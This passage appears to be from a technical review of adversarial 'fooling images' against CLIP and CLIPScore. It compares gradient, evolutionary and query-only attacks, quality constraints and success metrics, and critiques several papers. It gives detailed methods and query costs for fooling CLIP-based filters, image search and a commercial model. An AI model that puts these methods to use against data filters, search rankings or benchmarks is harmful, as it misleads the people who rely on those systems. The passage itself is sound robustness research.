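PGD makes most of its progress early. In another run by Zhang and colleagues, 200 steps with a cap of 16 gave 0.77, compared with 0.96 after 7,500 steps. Researchers who only need to change a label often stop even sooner. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), which tests a defence for CLIP, uses 50 steps and a cap of 4 for its targeted attacks. These attacks raise the target label's probability among all the labels, which they can also do by lowering the other labels' scores, so they test CLIPScore less directly than attacks that raise a single cosine.

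### Three searches for the same ten paintings

Freiberger and colleagues tried free descent, PGD and a search without gradients on the same ten painting titles, each time raising the lowest of the ten cosines. They chose well-known paintings because CLIP had probably been trained on them and could tell them apart, so a fooling image would have to outscore real paintings that CLIP matched to their titles with high confidence. They used ViT-L/14@336px, a larger version of CLIP that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, or 338,688 pixel values.

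Free descent used the settings described above. PGD started from an existing picture and took 1,000 steps, with α = 1 and ε = 15 on the 0-to-255 scale.

The search without gradients used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES. It draws candidates at random around a central point, scores them, moves the centre towards the best ones, and spreads later candidates further along directions that have worked well. This is impractical with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, so Freiberger and colleagues searched over 7,056 numbers instead, which the decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a full picture. CMA-ES generated the numbers, the decoder made the picture, and CLIP scored it. Each of the 18,000 rounds tested 31 candidates, for a total of 558,000 images. The idea came from earlier work that used the same kind of search to make artificial fingerprints that match many people.

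| Image | Mean over the ten titles | Lowest and highest | Score for "Random noise image" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True paintings, each with its own title | 0.29 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.12–0.18 |
| Free descent | 0.54 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.24 |
| PGD | 0.46 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.22 |
| CMA-ES with a decoder | 0.33 | 0.32–0.38 | 0.27 |

Free descent scores highest, as expected, since it has the fewest restrictions. The cap lowers PGD's score by about 0.08. CMA-ES comes last and scores only slightly higher than the real paintings, but it had no gradients and was limited to pictures that the decoder can make. Running gradient descent through the same decoder would show which of these limits matters more. The ranking is also based on one image per method.

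The last column is a control, since none of the searches targeted that text. The free-descent image looks like noise to a person, but it scores only 0.24 for "Random noise image", less than half its score for each painting. The image therefore does not score highly for every text.

### From paintings to a thousand labels

The same team repeated the attack on labels from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, using the ViT-L/14 model and smaller images. For 25 randomly chosen classes, they made one fooling image with each method and compared its scores with those of the real validation photographs of those classes. The free-descent image outscored 99.92% of the photographs, the PGD image 99.76% and the CMA-ES image 97.92%.

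ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, or 1,250 for 25 classes, so the percentages correspond to 1, 3 and 26 real photographs that the fooling image did not outscore. The CMA-ES image did well with scores of only around 0.30 because most of the real photographs score even lower. It needed a longer search than the paintings, with 50,000 rounds of 28 candidates, or 1.4 million images.

The fooling images also scored well for untargeted labels. Averaged over the other 975 classes, the free descent images outscored 87.3% of the real photographs, the PGD images 88.6%, and the CMA-ES images 74.0%. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this to similarity of meaning, since ImageNet takes its labels from a hierarchy in which many classes are closely related. To test this, they used PGD to make more images, each targeting half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" or "musical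 instrument". With a few exceptions, each image scored only slightly lower for the other half.

This experiment shows that the effect extends to related terms, but not that relatedness causes it. Short class labels sit close together in CLIP's embedding space whatever they mean, so an image vector that points at the middle of 25 random labels will also be fairly close to most of the other labels. Testing the "dog" image on vegetables and musical instruments would help separate the two explanations.

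A single image can target far more than 25 classes. The team made ten PGD images for each of several target counts, up to all 1,000 classes, and kept the best image from each search in case later steps had overshot. Scores fell as the number of targets grew, but even the images for all 1,000 classes scored at least as high as most real photographs. The decline is gentle partly because the ceiling on the average cosine, described in the previous section, barely drops as labels are added. If the mean cosine between labels is 0.5, the ceiling is 0.72 for 25 labels and 0.71 for 1,000.

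The attack also worked on other models. Freiberger and colleagues made new PGD images for BLIP and SigLIP, two later models that also learn to match images with text, and for a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder, an older type of network than the transformers in their main tests. The images for BLIP and SigLIP scored clearly above real photographs. Those for the ResNet version only matched the photographs' scores, so the attack was somewhat less effective there. Because the team made separate images for each model, these results don't show that one image can fool several models at once.

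### Changing one number at a time

The decoder and the evolutionary search are more machinery than an attacker needs. Gupta and colleagues start from a white canvas and repeat a very simple procedure:

1. Choose at random one pixel channel (the red, green or blue value of one pixel) that the search has not yet changed.
2. Replace it with a random value.
3. Ask the model for the new score.
4. Keep the change if the score went up, and undo it otherwise.

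Each target prompt gets 50,000 tries. The search never revisits a change it has kept, so the score can only rise. The finished image is a white square with scattered coloured dots.

With class labels as targets and a version of ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP as the model, changing only 0.29% of the channels on average, or about 437, was enough to raise the mean cosine above that of real photographs. The intended label ranked first out of 1,000 in 94.1% of cases and in the top five in 98.5%.

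The attack also works for full captions. When the target was the average vector of a Flickr photograph's captions, the dotted canvas scored 0.351, compared with 0.340 for the photograph itself. The right target ranked first among 1,000 in 87.6% of cases. Results were similar for class labels on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32, which has the same architecture as CLIPScore's model but different weights. The mean score rose from 0.203 to 0.351, and the intended label ranked first 91.3% of the time.

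The score rises because of how the dots are selected, not merely because there are a few dots on white. Gupta and colleagues tested this by changing the same number of channels on each canvas, but with random positions and values. These images averaged 0.138, which is lower than the untouched canvas. The intended label came first in 0.1% of cases, exactly what chance would give with 1,000 labels.

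The starting canvas makes a big difference:

| Starting canvas | Cosine before | Cosine after | Intended label first |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.176 | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| Black | 0.189 | 0.260 | 35.3% |
| Random noise | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.1% |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that their search fails from noise because a few dots are lost in it, whereas on a plain background they make up nearly all of the picture's content. Defenders still can't assume that an attack starting from noise will fail, since free descent also began with random pixels and reached 0.54 on ten prompts at once. A gradient step can adjust every pixel value together, while this search has to find an improvement in one channel at a time.

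Only about 437 in 50,000 tries raised the score, less than 1%. If the score changed linearly with each channel, and upward and downward slopes were equally common, about half of the tries should have raised it. The jump from white to a much darker value is probably too large for the slope at the white canvas to predict its effect. Rounding in the model's arithmetic could also hide very small rises. Whatever the cause, the first-order estimate that works for tiny changes across a whole photograph describes this search poorly.

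Gupta and colleagues also found that the images rarely work on another encoder or after mild compression, so these success rates apply only to the exact file and model tested.

### Buying queries and borrowing models

Zhang and colleagues also tried the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, and it did much worse than PGD. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels within the cap and keeps the changes that help. Their version also tries to lower the scores of labels other than the target. Against ImageBind with a cap of 16, it reached a cosine of only 0.37 after 100,000 queries, compared with 0.96 for PGD.

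For many purposes 0.37 is enough, since true pairs average 0.29. When the researchers stopped each search as soon as the target label ranked first, the attack succeeded on 98% of the photographs after an average of 18,942 queries. Against AudioCLIP, the attack needed only 4,112 queries for a success rate of 100%.

They also attacked Titan, a commercial Amazon model with private weights. The Square attack made the target label the best match in 30% of cases, using an average of about 20,900 queries per image, which cost roughly $1.26 at Amazon's price at the time. The attacked images scored 0.40 on average, below the 0.47 of true pairs, so Titan was a harder target than the open models.

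An attacker can make fewer queries to a private model by first optimising the image on a public model, in the hope that it works on both. Images made on an OpenCLIP transformer fooled ImageBind every time but AudioCLIP only 1% of the time, because AudioCLIP's image encoder is based on a ResNet. Optimising against an OpenCLIP transformer and an OpenCLIP ResNet together raised the success rate on AudioCLIP to 90% and kept it at 100% on ImageBind.

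These conditions are favourable because both targets are derived from CLIP. The AudioCLIP figures come from a partly trained version that had stayed close to CLIP, and the images failed on the fully trained version. On Titan, only 3% of the borrowed images worked unchanged, but they made better starting points for the Square attack, which then succeeded in 42% of cases with about 18,000 queries.

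### What each method costs

| Method | Access | Work for one image | Cosine reached | True images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free descent, ten titles (Freiberger and colleagues) | Weights | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| PGD, ten titles, cap of 15 (Freiberger and colleagues) | Weights | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| PGD, one label, cap of 1 (Zhang and colleagues) | Weights | 7,500 gradient steps | 0.57 | 0.29 |
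| CMA-ES with a decoder, ten titles (Freiberger and colleagues) | Scores | 558,000 images scored | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Square attack, one label, cap of 16 (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores | 100,000 images scored | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Dots on a white canvas, one label (Gupta and colleagues) | Scores | 50,000 images scored | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The rows involve different models and tasks, so small differences between them are not informative, but the gap between the gradient methods and the others is much larger. A gradient step runs the encoder forwards and then backwards, which as a rule of thumb takes about as much computation as scoring three images. By that measure, free descent on the ten titles took the equivalent of 3,000 scored images, and CMA-ES used almost 190 times as much computation to reach a much lower score. Liu and colleagues saw a smaller gap in their image generator, where Adam ran about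 20 times faster than an optimiser they class as gradient-free.

Gradient steps can still require a lot of computation when there are many images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) used gradient ascent to move AI-generated pictures far through CLIP's space while leaving them visually nearly unchanged, but limited the experiment to a small subset of images because of the computation required. For a single fooling image, the amount of computation hardly matters. Even the white-canvas attack, which makes 50,000 tries per image, is quick on good hardware. Gupta and colleagues processed 1,000 targets in 2.4 hours on one graphics processor, or about 8.5 seconds each.

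Since CLIPScore's weights are public, the slower methods are useful mainly against private systems, where the attacker also depends on what the system reveals. In the white-canvas attack, the changes that the search kept raised the cosine by only 0.0004 each on average. Rounding scores to two decimals would hide nearly all of these gains, and returning only a ranked list of pictures would give the search even less information.

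## Keeping the image presentable: pixel limits and other quality constraints

An attacker who wants to save a fooling image as a file, or get it past a person, has to restrict the search. Papers often describe such restrictions as protecting "visual quality", which can mean three things: keeping pixel values within the range a screen can display, keeping the image close to a particular original, or making it look natural, like a photograph or painting.

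An attacker may want an image to have displayable pixel values, stay close to the original picture, and look natural. Each aim needs its own constraint, because an image can meet one and fail the others. Random coloured dots have displayable pixel values but do not look natural, and a photograph of a harbour looks natural but is not close to an original picture of sunflowers. A range limit keeps pixel values displayable. A perturbation budget keeps the image close to the original, and so does a limit on perceptual distance, a formula meant to predict how different two pictures look to people. To get a natural look, an attacker can search among the outputs of an image generator.

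### Keeping pixel values in range

On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, an ordinary image file cannot store a value of 1.2. The simplest remedy is to clip every value to the range after each step. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, a method for making pictures with CLIP alone, use a formula instead. The search adjusts an unrestricted number $u$ for each pixel value, and the value itself is

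$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(u).$$

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so $x$ always stays between 0 and 1. A $u$ of 0 gives an $x$ of 0.5, which is mid-grey, and a $u$ of 2 gives 0.98.

FoCLIP, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2025, uses a penalty. Its pixel-range term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl[\max(x_j - b_{\text{upper}},\,0) + \max(b_{\text{lower}} - x_j,\,0)\Bigr],$$

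where $n$ is the number of pixel values and the two $b$'s are the chosen bounds. With bounds of 0 and 1, a pixel value of 1.2 adds 0.2 to the sum, a value of −0.1 adds 0.1, and a value of 0.7 adds nothing. The full loss multiplies this term by a weight β.

Unlike clipping or tanh, a penalty only discourages values outside the range. A value will stay outside if moving it back would lower the score by more than it lowers the penalty. In the earlier signed-step example, changing every pixel value by 2/255 raised the cosine by 0.08, so the slopes of the score add up to about 10. If every value were outside the range, the slopes of the penalty would add up to β. With slopes like these, β must therefore exceed about 10 for the penalty to outweigh the score for a typical pixel value. Chen and colleagues do not report their β.

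The penalty is zero for every image whose pixel values are within the range, whether it shows sunflowers, a harbour or pure noise. It therefore cannot by itself keep the result close to the original or make it look natural. Even a strict range limit does not do that. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from a noisy grey image and raised its cosine similarity with a chosen text while keeping all pixel values valid. With ordinary CLIP models, the search mainly produced noise.

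### FoCLIP's experiments

Chen and colleagues tested FoCLIP on the ten painting titles with ViT-L/14@336px, the same model that Freiberger and colleagues had attacked. They first ran 1,000 steps from the sunflower picture at a learning rate of 7, then a longer search of 50,000 steps at a rate of 0.1. The longer search takes finer steps but doesn't allow more total change to the image, since its steps multiplied by its learning rate come to 5,000, compared with 7,000 for the short run. The highest score for any title was 0.709, for the Mona Lisa. They also used the short run's settings to attack groups of 25 to 100 ImageNet classes on ViT-L/14.

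The FoCLIP paper reports that FoCLIP scores higher than free descent and produces better-looking images, since free descent leaves noise-like patterns. But Freiberger and colleagues started free descent from random pixels, while FoCLIP starts from a recognisable picture, so some of the sunflowers may remain visible after the search with or without the penalty.

The longer search also served to choose the bounds. Chen and colleagues varied the lower bound between −1 and 0 and the upper bound between 0 and 1, and compared the average score with how clear the image looked:

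| Bounds | Average score | Appearance, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | nearly 0.66 | Not much different from the clearest |
| [−0.80, 0.50] | about 0.65 | Relatively clear |
| [−0.17, 0.90] | about 0.64 | Very clear |
| [−0.06, 0.55] | 0.32 | Clearest |
| [−0.15, 0.80] | about 0.2 | Very unclear |

They recommend bounds near [0, 1] and suggest two possible reasons: gradients behave badly outside this range, and the range preserves the original colours. The recommendation is sensible, if only because these are the values a file can store. The rest of the table is much harder to interpret.

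The clearest image came from an upper bound of 0.55. The penalty probably didn't cause that clarity, because bright yellow petals have red and green values well above the bound, so the penalty would darken the original sunflowers. The search may instead have stopped before it had changed the picture much, since the image's score of 0.32 is barely higher than the 0.29 that real paintings average with their own titles.

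The low score at [−0.15, 0.80] is stranger. Widening the bounds slightly, to [−0.17, 0.90], more than triples it, and the narrower bounds of [−0.06, 0.55] also give a higher score, 0.32. Widening the bounds can never increase an image's penalty, so the search at [−0.15, 0.80] could have found the image that scored 0.32 under the narrower bounds, with no higher loss. Unless that image had a large penalty or very uneven scores, it was a better solution than the one the search found.

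The dip to 0.2 is therefore probably a failure of the search. If one run can fail this badly, other differences in the table could also be due to chance, so the experiment needs several runs for each pair of bounds. Restarting from the same picture would give nearly the same result, so the repeats should add a little random noise to the sunflower picture or use different starting pictures.

The same problem affects the ablation, in which Chen and colleagues ran the attack without the pixel-range penalty, without the variance term, and with the average score alone. They conclude from the resulting pictures and average scores that each term has a function and that the full loss balances score and visual quality. The version with the average score alone is a useful control because it is unconstrained descent starting from the sunflower image. However, they judged quality by looking at only one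 picture per version. The ablation also cannot show that the penalty makes higher scores possible. Removing a penalty never lowers the highest score an image can reach, so if the score drops without it, the penalty must have helped the search find higher-scoring images.

### Would the score survive saving the file?

Chen and colleagues report no human ratings and neither SSIM nor LPIPS, two common measures of image similarity. They also do not say whether they clipped the images and rounded them to 8 bits, the 256 levels per colour in an ordinary image file, before scoring them.

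Rounding alone should not change the score much. It moves each pixel value by at most half a level, in effectively random directions, so most of the effects cancel. In the earlier estimate, random changes of two levels moved the cosine by only about 0.0002.

Clipping could matter much more, because its effects do not cancel. Pixel values usually leave the range because this raises the score, so bringing them back lowers it. If a tenth of the values in a 224 by 224 image lie 0.05 outside the range, and the slopes have the 0.00007 average from the earlier example, clipping would lower the cosine by about 0.05. The loss could be larger for an image made with bounds of [−0.80, 0.50], where a value can fall far below black without penalty.

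Saving the image, reloading it and rescoring it would settle the question in seconds. The issue does not arise for the PGD image of Freiberger and colleagues, because they searched over whole numbers from 0 to 255, which a file stores exactly.

### How visible is a change?

A perturbation budget limits how far each pixel value can move, but not how noticeable the result is. SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes closer to measuring that. It compares matching patches $x$ and $y$ of two pictures:

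$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance of the two patches, which is high when they are light and dark in the same places. The constants, usually $C_1 = (0.01\times 255)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03\times 255)^2$, prevent division by very small numbers. The whole picture's score is the average over patches, and identical pictures get 1.

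To see how the same budget affects different pictures, take a patch of almost plain sky with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels and a patch of foliage with a standard deviation of 50. If every pixel in both patches moves up or down by ε at random, the formula gives:

| ε, out of 255 | SSIM of the sky | SSIM of the foliage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 0.23 | 0.96 |

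The numbers are only a rough guide because an attack's changes are not random, but the contrast is large. A cap of 15 almost destroys the structure of a plain sky but hardly affects foliage. This supports the warning from Freiberger and colleagues, whose images at that cap had visible artefacts, that a cunning attacker could choose a starting picture that hides such artefacts.

SSIM still works on brightness patterns, and according to Croce and colleagues it does not capture similarity of meaning well. LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two pictures inside a trained neural network:

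$$\text{LPIPS}(x,y) = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\bigl\lVert \mathbf{w}_l \odot \bigl(\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{\,l}_{hw}(y)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

At layer $l$, the network produces a vector for each of $H_l \times W_l$ positions in the picture. LPIPS rescales each vector to length 1, giving $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$. At each position, it subtracts one picture's vector from the other's, multiplies each component of the difference by a weight from $\mathbf{w}_l$, and squares the length of the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers. The weights come from training on human judgments of which pictures look more alike. LPIPS is a distance, so identical pictures get 0 and larger values mean a bigger difference.

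Because measures like LPIPS are neural networks, an attacker can fool them too. Croce and colleagues tested this on NIGHTS, a dataset in which people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a reference picture. DreamSim, a newer measure that combines three networks, matched people's choices 96.2% of the time. After an attack that changed the reference's pixel values by at most 4 out of 255, the match rate fell to 0.5%. For a version of LPIPS trained to resist such attacks, it fell from 71.6% to 16.2%.

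In those tests, tiny changes misled the measure about which pictures were alike. An attacker would benefit from a different failure, where people can easily see a change but the measured distance stays small. Croce and colleagues demonstrated this for CLIP's own image-to-image similarity. They altered a grey image to move its vector towards that of a photograph, and with an ordinary CLIP model the result looked like noise. An attacker who adds LPIPS to the loss might exploit LPIPS in the same way, so a low LPIPS distance is better evidence of quality if the attack did not optimise it, and ratings by people would be better evidence still.

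### How large a budget does an attack need?

Freiberger and colleagues needed a cap above 10 to target many prompts and used 15, whereas a cap of 1 was enough for Zhang and colleagues to target a single label. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports targeted attacks on LLaVA, a chatbot that processes images through CLIP's image encoder. With a cap of 2, every attack made the chatbot produce the attacker's chosen text. The test measured the chatbot's text rather than CLIPScore, but the attacks worked by changing the encoder's output.

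Matching many prompts is harder than matching one. In the earlier example of ten prompts with a ceiling of 0.68, an image vector must have a cosine of 0.30/0.68, or 0.44, with the prompts' mean direction to average a cosine of 0.30 with the prompts. This means it must be within 64° of that direction, whereas a cosine of 0.30 with a single prompt only requires it to be within 73° of that prompt.

That difference is modest, and Zhang and colleagues turned the image vector further than either case requires, to a cosine of 0.57, with a cap of just 1. The number of prompts is therefore probably not the only reason Freiberger and colleagues needed a cap of 15. They also attacked a different model, took far fewer steps, and moved each pixel value by a whole level at every step, which is coarse when the cap is small. An experiment that varied the cap and the number of prompts on one model, with enough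 fine steps, would separate these causes. Until then, the figure of 15 describes one attack, and defenders should not assume smaller changes are harmless.

### Searching inside a generator

An attacker who needs a natural-looking picture, but not a particular one, can search the inputs of an image generator. A generator trained on photographs should produce something like a photograph for most inputs. Liu and colleagues fooled CLIP this way, raising a BigGAN picture's score for a cat while it remained a natural-looking picture of a dog.

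Freiberger and colleagues also ran their black-box search through part of a generator, the decoder of Stable Diffusion, but the resulting images were unrecognisable. The decoder cannot make most images, but it can make meaningless ones because it will decode any set of numbers, including sets that no real picture would produce. Stable Diffusion uses a separate process, diffusion, to find numbers that correspond to plausible pictures, and their search did not include this step. An attacker who wants natural images has to keep the search near inputs that the generator normally receives, which may lower the score.

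### When the constraint makes the image show the target

A constraint can also work too well for the attacker. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built an image from layers at many resolutions. The coarsest layer is a single pixel, the next is 2 by 2, and so on up to 224 by 224. Their method enlarges each layer $P_r$ to full size and adds them all to the starting image $x_0$:

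$$x = x_0 + \sum_{r=1}^{224}\text{enlarge}(P_r).$$

The search then adjusts all the layers at once to raise the cosine with a text.

They tested the parts of the method one at a time on versions of CLIP from OpenCLIP, with "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" as the target. Changing only the full-resolution layer gave an image that looked like pure noise. Adding random pixel noise at every step produced a hint of structure. Random shifts of the image brought out the shapes of buildings, and the full set of layers produced a clearly recognisable picture. The noise and shifts help because a pattern that depends on exact pixel values in exact positions stops working when those values or positions change.

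It is less obvious why the extra layers matter. The full-resolution layer can already express any image, so they do not add or exclude a single picture. They do change how fast different patterns grow. Suppose one coarse value covers a block of four pixels, so that each pixel's brightness is its own fine value plus the shared coarse one. By the chain rule, the slope for the coarse value is the sum of the four pixels' slopes:

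- If the slopes are 1, 1, 1 and 1, the coarse value moves by 4 units while each fine value moves by 1, so every pixel moves by 5.
- If the slopes are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the coarse value does not move, and every pixel moves by only 1.

The slope for a coarse value that covers a whole colour channel of a 224 by 224 image is the sum of 50,176 pixel slopes. Plain gradient descent, which both of Fort's papers use, therefore makes smooth patterns grow much faster than fine, speckled ones. This probably explains only part of why the method works so well, and Fort and Whitaker write that they lack a complete theory.

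Their later version adds the tanh formula, which keeps the pixels in range, and needs only 100 steps. They used three CLIP models together, including the ViT-B/32 model behind CLIPScore, but found that one was enough. In their comparison, random noise, shifts and several models together gave some structure, but the image became coherent only with the layers. The power in the finished image is inversely proportional to the square of spatial frequency, as it is in natural photographs. Quality varied between runs and prompts, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

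An attempt to fool CLIPScore fails if the altered image becomes a recognisable picture of the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also started from a painting of Isaac Newton and raised its score for "Albert Einstein". The face changed until people and two AI models recognised Einstein. Because the picture came to resemble the text as its score rose, it does not meet the definition of a fooling image. Croce and colleagues got recognisable pictures without the layers, by searching against versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks.

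Even with this method, an image can score highly without showing the target. Fort and Whitaker found that an image with the target's name written in it could get a high CLIP score. To prevent this, they gave the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the objective, so that images containing text scored lower.

The method also doesn't always produce recognisable images. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used it to match more than 100 concepts inside Gemma 3, a model that handles both text and images. When given the category as a hint, GPT-5 recognised the images made from Gemma 3's first layer for more than half of the animals but only about 30% of the celebrations. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. These images were made to match a vector inside a different kind of model, so the rates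 may not carry over to CLIPScore. An attacker could still use the method and keep only the high-scoring images that nobody recognises.

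## Measuring whether the attack succeeded

Whether a fooling image's score counts as high depends on what it is compared with. A tester can compare it with the same image's score before the attack, with the scores of images that really match the prompt, or with the scores of competing texts or pictures. An image can pass one comparison and fail another. The tester also needs a judge other than CLIPScore to check that the image still does not show what the prompt describes.

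### The rise in score and the margin over true images

The first number to record is the rise, which is the final score minus the score of the starting image:

$$\Delta s = s(x_{\text{fool}}, c) - s(x_{\text{start}}, c).$$

In the white-canvas attack, the mean cosine went from 0.176 to 0.331, a rise of 0.155. This shows that the search worked, but an image that rises from 0.05 to 0.20 has also gained 0.15, and it still scores no better than many unrelated pictures. The tester therefore also needs the margin over true images:

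$$m = s(x_{\text{fool}}, c) - \bar{s}_{\text{true}}(c),$$

where $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}(c)$ is the average score of images that do show what $c$ describes. Real photographs averaged 0.267 in that experiment, so the margin was 0.065. Dividing the rise by the distance from the blank canvas to the real photographs combines the two numbers. That distance is 0.091, so the dotted canvases went about 1.7 times as far as they needed to go to match an average photograph.

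Whether a margin is large depends on how much the scores of true images vary. Freiberger and colleagues scored ten paintings, each against its own title, and the scores had a mean of 0.290 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Their black-box image averaged 0.334 on the same titles, about two standard deviations above the paintings' mean. The free-descent image averaged 0.543, almost 13 standard deviations above it. Ten paintings are a small sample, but the contrast between these two margins is clear.

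### What FoCLIP's percentages mean

Some papers report a percentage gain instead of the scores themselves. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 42.7% on the ten painting titles but do not name the baseline. Their best images average nearly 0.66. The table compares that score with four possible baselines from Freiberger and colleagues. The table's percentages are calculated from the published scores, and neither paper reports them.

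| Baseline | Average over the ten titles | FoCLIP's 0.66 is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| True paintings | 0.290 | 128% |
| Black-box image (CMA-ES) | 0.334 | 98% |
| PGD image | 0.464 | 42% |
| Free-descent image | 0.543 | 22% |

A 42.7% gain that ends at 0.66 must have started at about 0.46, which suggests that the baseline is the PGD image. If so, the 42.7% figure compares FoCLIP with the second-best of the earlier images, and the gain over the best one is only 22%. The comparison with PGD is also uneven, because PGD could change each pixel value by at most 15 out of 255, while FoCLIP has no such limit.

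A reader might reasonably take "improvement" to mean the rise from the starting picture of sunflowers. Paintings average about 0.12 with the wrong titles, and if the sunflowers scored the same, the gain from that baseline would be 450% rather than 22%.

The paper's other headline figure is an average gain of 27.3% on ImageNet classes. The paper again states no baseline, and it gives no average score either, so readers cannot check this figure the same way. A 27.3% gain would raise a score of 0.25 to 0.32, roughly the level of a good match, or a score of 0.45 to 0.57, far above that level.

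Percentages of a cosine are also a problem because a score of zero does not mark the absence of a match. Unrelated paintings already score 0.12, so part of every score does not reflect the match. Subtracting 0.12 from both sides raises FoCLIP's lead over the true paintings from 128% to 218% without any change to the images. Switching to another of the usual scales does not help, because multiplying scores by 2.5 or 100 leaves the percentages unchanged. The remedy is to report the starting score, the true images' score and the final score, so that readers can calculate the percentages themselves.

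### The share of true images outscored

A mean can hide the true images that still beat the fooling image. Freiberger and colleagues therefore count how many it outscores. If $V$ is a collection of real images $x$, each with its true label $c$, the share is

$$\text{POI} = \frac{100}{|V|}\sum_{(x,c)\in V} \mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x_{\text{fool}}, c) > s(x, c)\bigr],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. The result does not depend on the scale, and it stays meaningful if the scores of true images are skewed.

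The measure shows little about how far an image outscores the photographs, however. The free-descent and black-box images for 25 ImageNet classes differed by only two percentage points (99.92% against 97.92%) because both were near the top of the scale. Pooling the classes can also hide a failure in one of them. The black-box image failed to outscore 26 of 1,250 photographs. If all 26 belonged to one class, it would have failed against more than half of that class's 50 photographs.

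A fooling image that outscores a high share of the true photographs may still not rank first in a search. If the 26 photographs that outscore it are spread evenly over the 25 classes, about one ranks ahead of it in each class. If the same 2.08% outscored it in a collection with 5,000 true photographs per class, 104 would rank ahead of it in each class, and few people would scroll that far. If it outscored 99.92% of them, only four would rank ahead.

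### Rank among texts and rank among pictures

Rank measures the competition directly, but there are two kinds. One fixes the image and ranks the texts. Gupta and colleagues use this kind, with a bank of $N$ target texts:

$$r_i(x) = 1 + \sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\bigl[s(x,c_j) > s(x,c_i)\bigr].$$

If three other texts score higher than the target, the target's rank is 4. The top-k success rate is the share of attacks that put the intended text among the first $k$:

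$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_i(x_i)\le k\bigr].$$

The size of the bank matters because chance alone gives a rate of $k/N$. A top-1 rate of 20% would be an excellent result with 1,000 texts but only chance level with five. With 1,000 texts, chance puts the target in the top five 0.5% of the time and gives a mean rank of 500.5. The control canvases with random dots had a top-five rate of 0.5% and a mean rank of 499.

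The mean and median ranks of the intended label can also differ widely. When the search began from a black canvas, the median rank was 6 but the mean was 66.5, because some attacks failed badly. Reporting both shows whether an attack is mediocre throughout or usually works well but sometimes fails.

An image's intended text can rank first without a high score, as long as the other texts score lower. Images that began as black canvases ended with a mean cosine of 0.260, slightly below the 0.267 of real photographs, yet the intended label ranked first among 1,000 for 35.3% of them. A large rise in score can also leave the target behind its competitors. When Gupta and colleagues used the vectors of pictures instead of texts as targets, the mean cosine doubled from 0.31 to 0.62, but the intended target ranked first only 27.8% of the time, presumably because the similarity to many competing pictures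 had risen as well.

A search engine reverses this test by ranking pictures for a given text. Zhang and colleagues measured how highly such a search ranks an adversarial hub, their term for a photograph altered to match many unrelated captions. On ImageBind, the hub came first for 85.1% of the 25,000 captions and reached the top ten for 99.0%. The ordinary photograph that turned up most often came first for only 102 captions.

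How serious the damage looks depends on $k$, and a company that monitored only the top ten results would hardly notice it. Before the attack, the correct photograph ranked first for 48.4% of the caption queries. With the hub in the gallery, this fell to 10.9%. The share of queries with the correct photograph in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because a single hub pushes each photograph down by at most one place.

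Testers should also try queries that the attacker did not anticipate. Zhang and colleagues built hubs from other collections of text and tested them on the same 25,000 captions. Hubs built from video captions ranked first for 35.8% of queries, those from sound descriptions for 10.6%, and those from text about bird species for 4.8%. The 85.1% therefore applies to an attacker who has a sample of the real queries.

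If the attacker wants to affect only some searches, measuring success requires both the success rate on the targeted queries and the rate on all the others. Zhang and colleagues made hubs for groups of captions with similar meanings. These hubs ranked first for every targeted query, but also for 8.6% of the full set of queries. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word ranked first for only 28.6% of the targeted queries, but for just 0.2% of the full set.

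### Choosing the measure to fit the use

Each use of CLIPScore turns the score into a decision in its own way, so each calls for a different measure.

| Use | What decides the outcome | Measure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Whether the score passes a threshold | Share of attacked images that pass |
| Image search | The picture's place among other pictures | Share of queries with the image in the top k |
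| Labelling images | The text's place among other texts | Top-k success rate |
| Comparing image generators | The average over many prompts | Change in the average |

A filter keeps every image that scores above its threshold, no matter how far above. With a threshold of 0.28, images scoring 0.29 and 0.87 both enter the training set, but an image whose score an attack doubles from 0.12 to 0.24 is still excluded.

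Altering one image barely changes a benchmark average. On the times-100 scale, raising one image's score from 26 to 60 lifts an average over 1,000 prompts by 0.034 points. In the comparison by Zhang and Wan, the best and worst of four generators were 0.63 points apart, so the owner of the worst one would have to alter 19 of the 1,000 images in this way to match the best.

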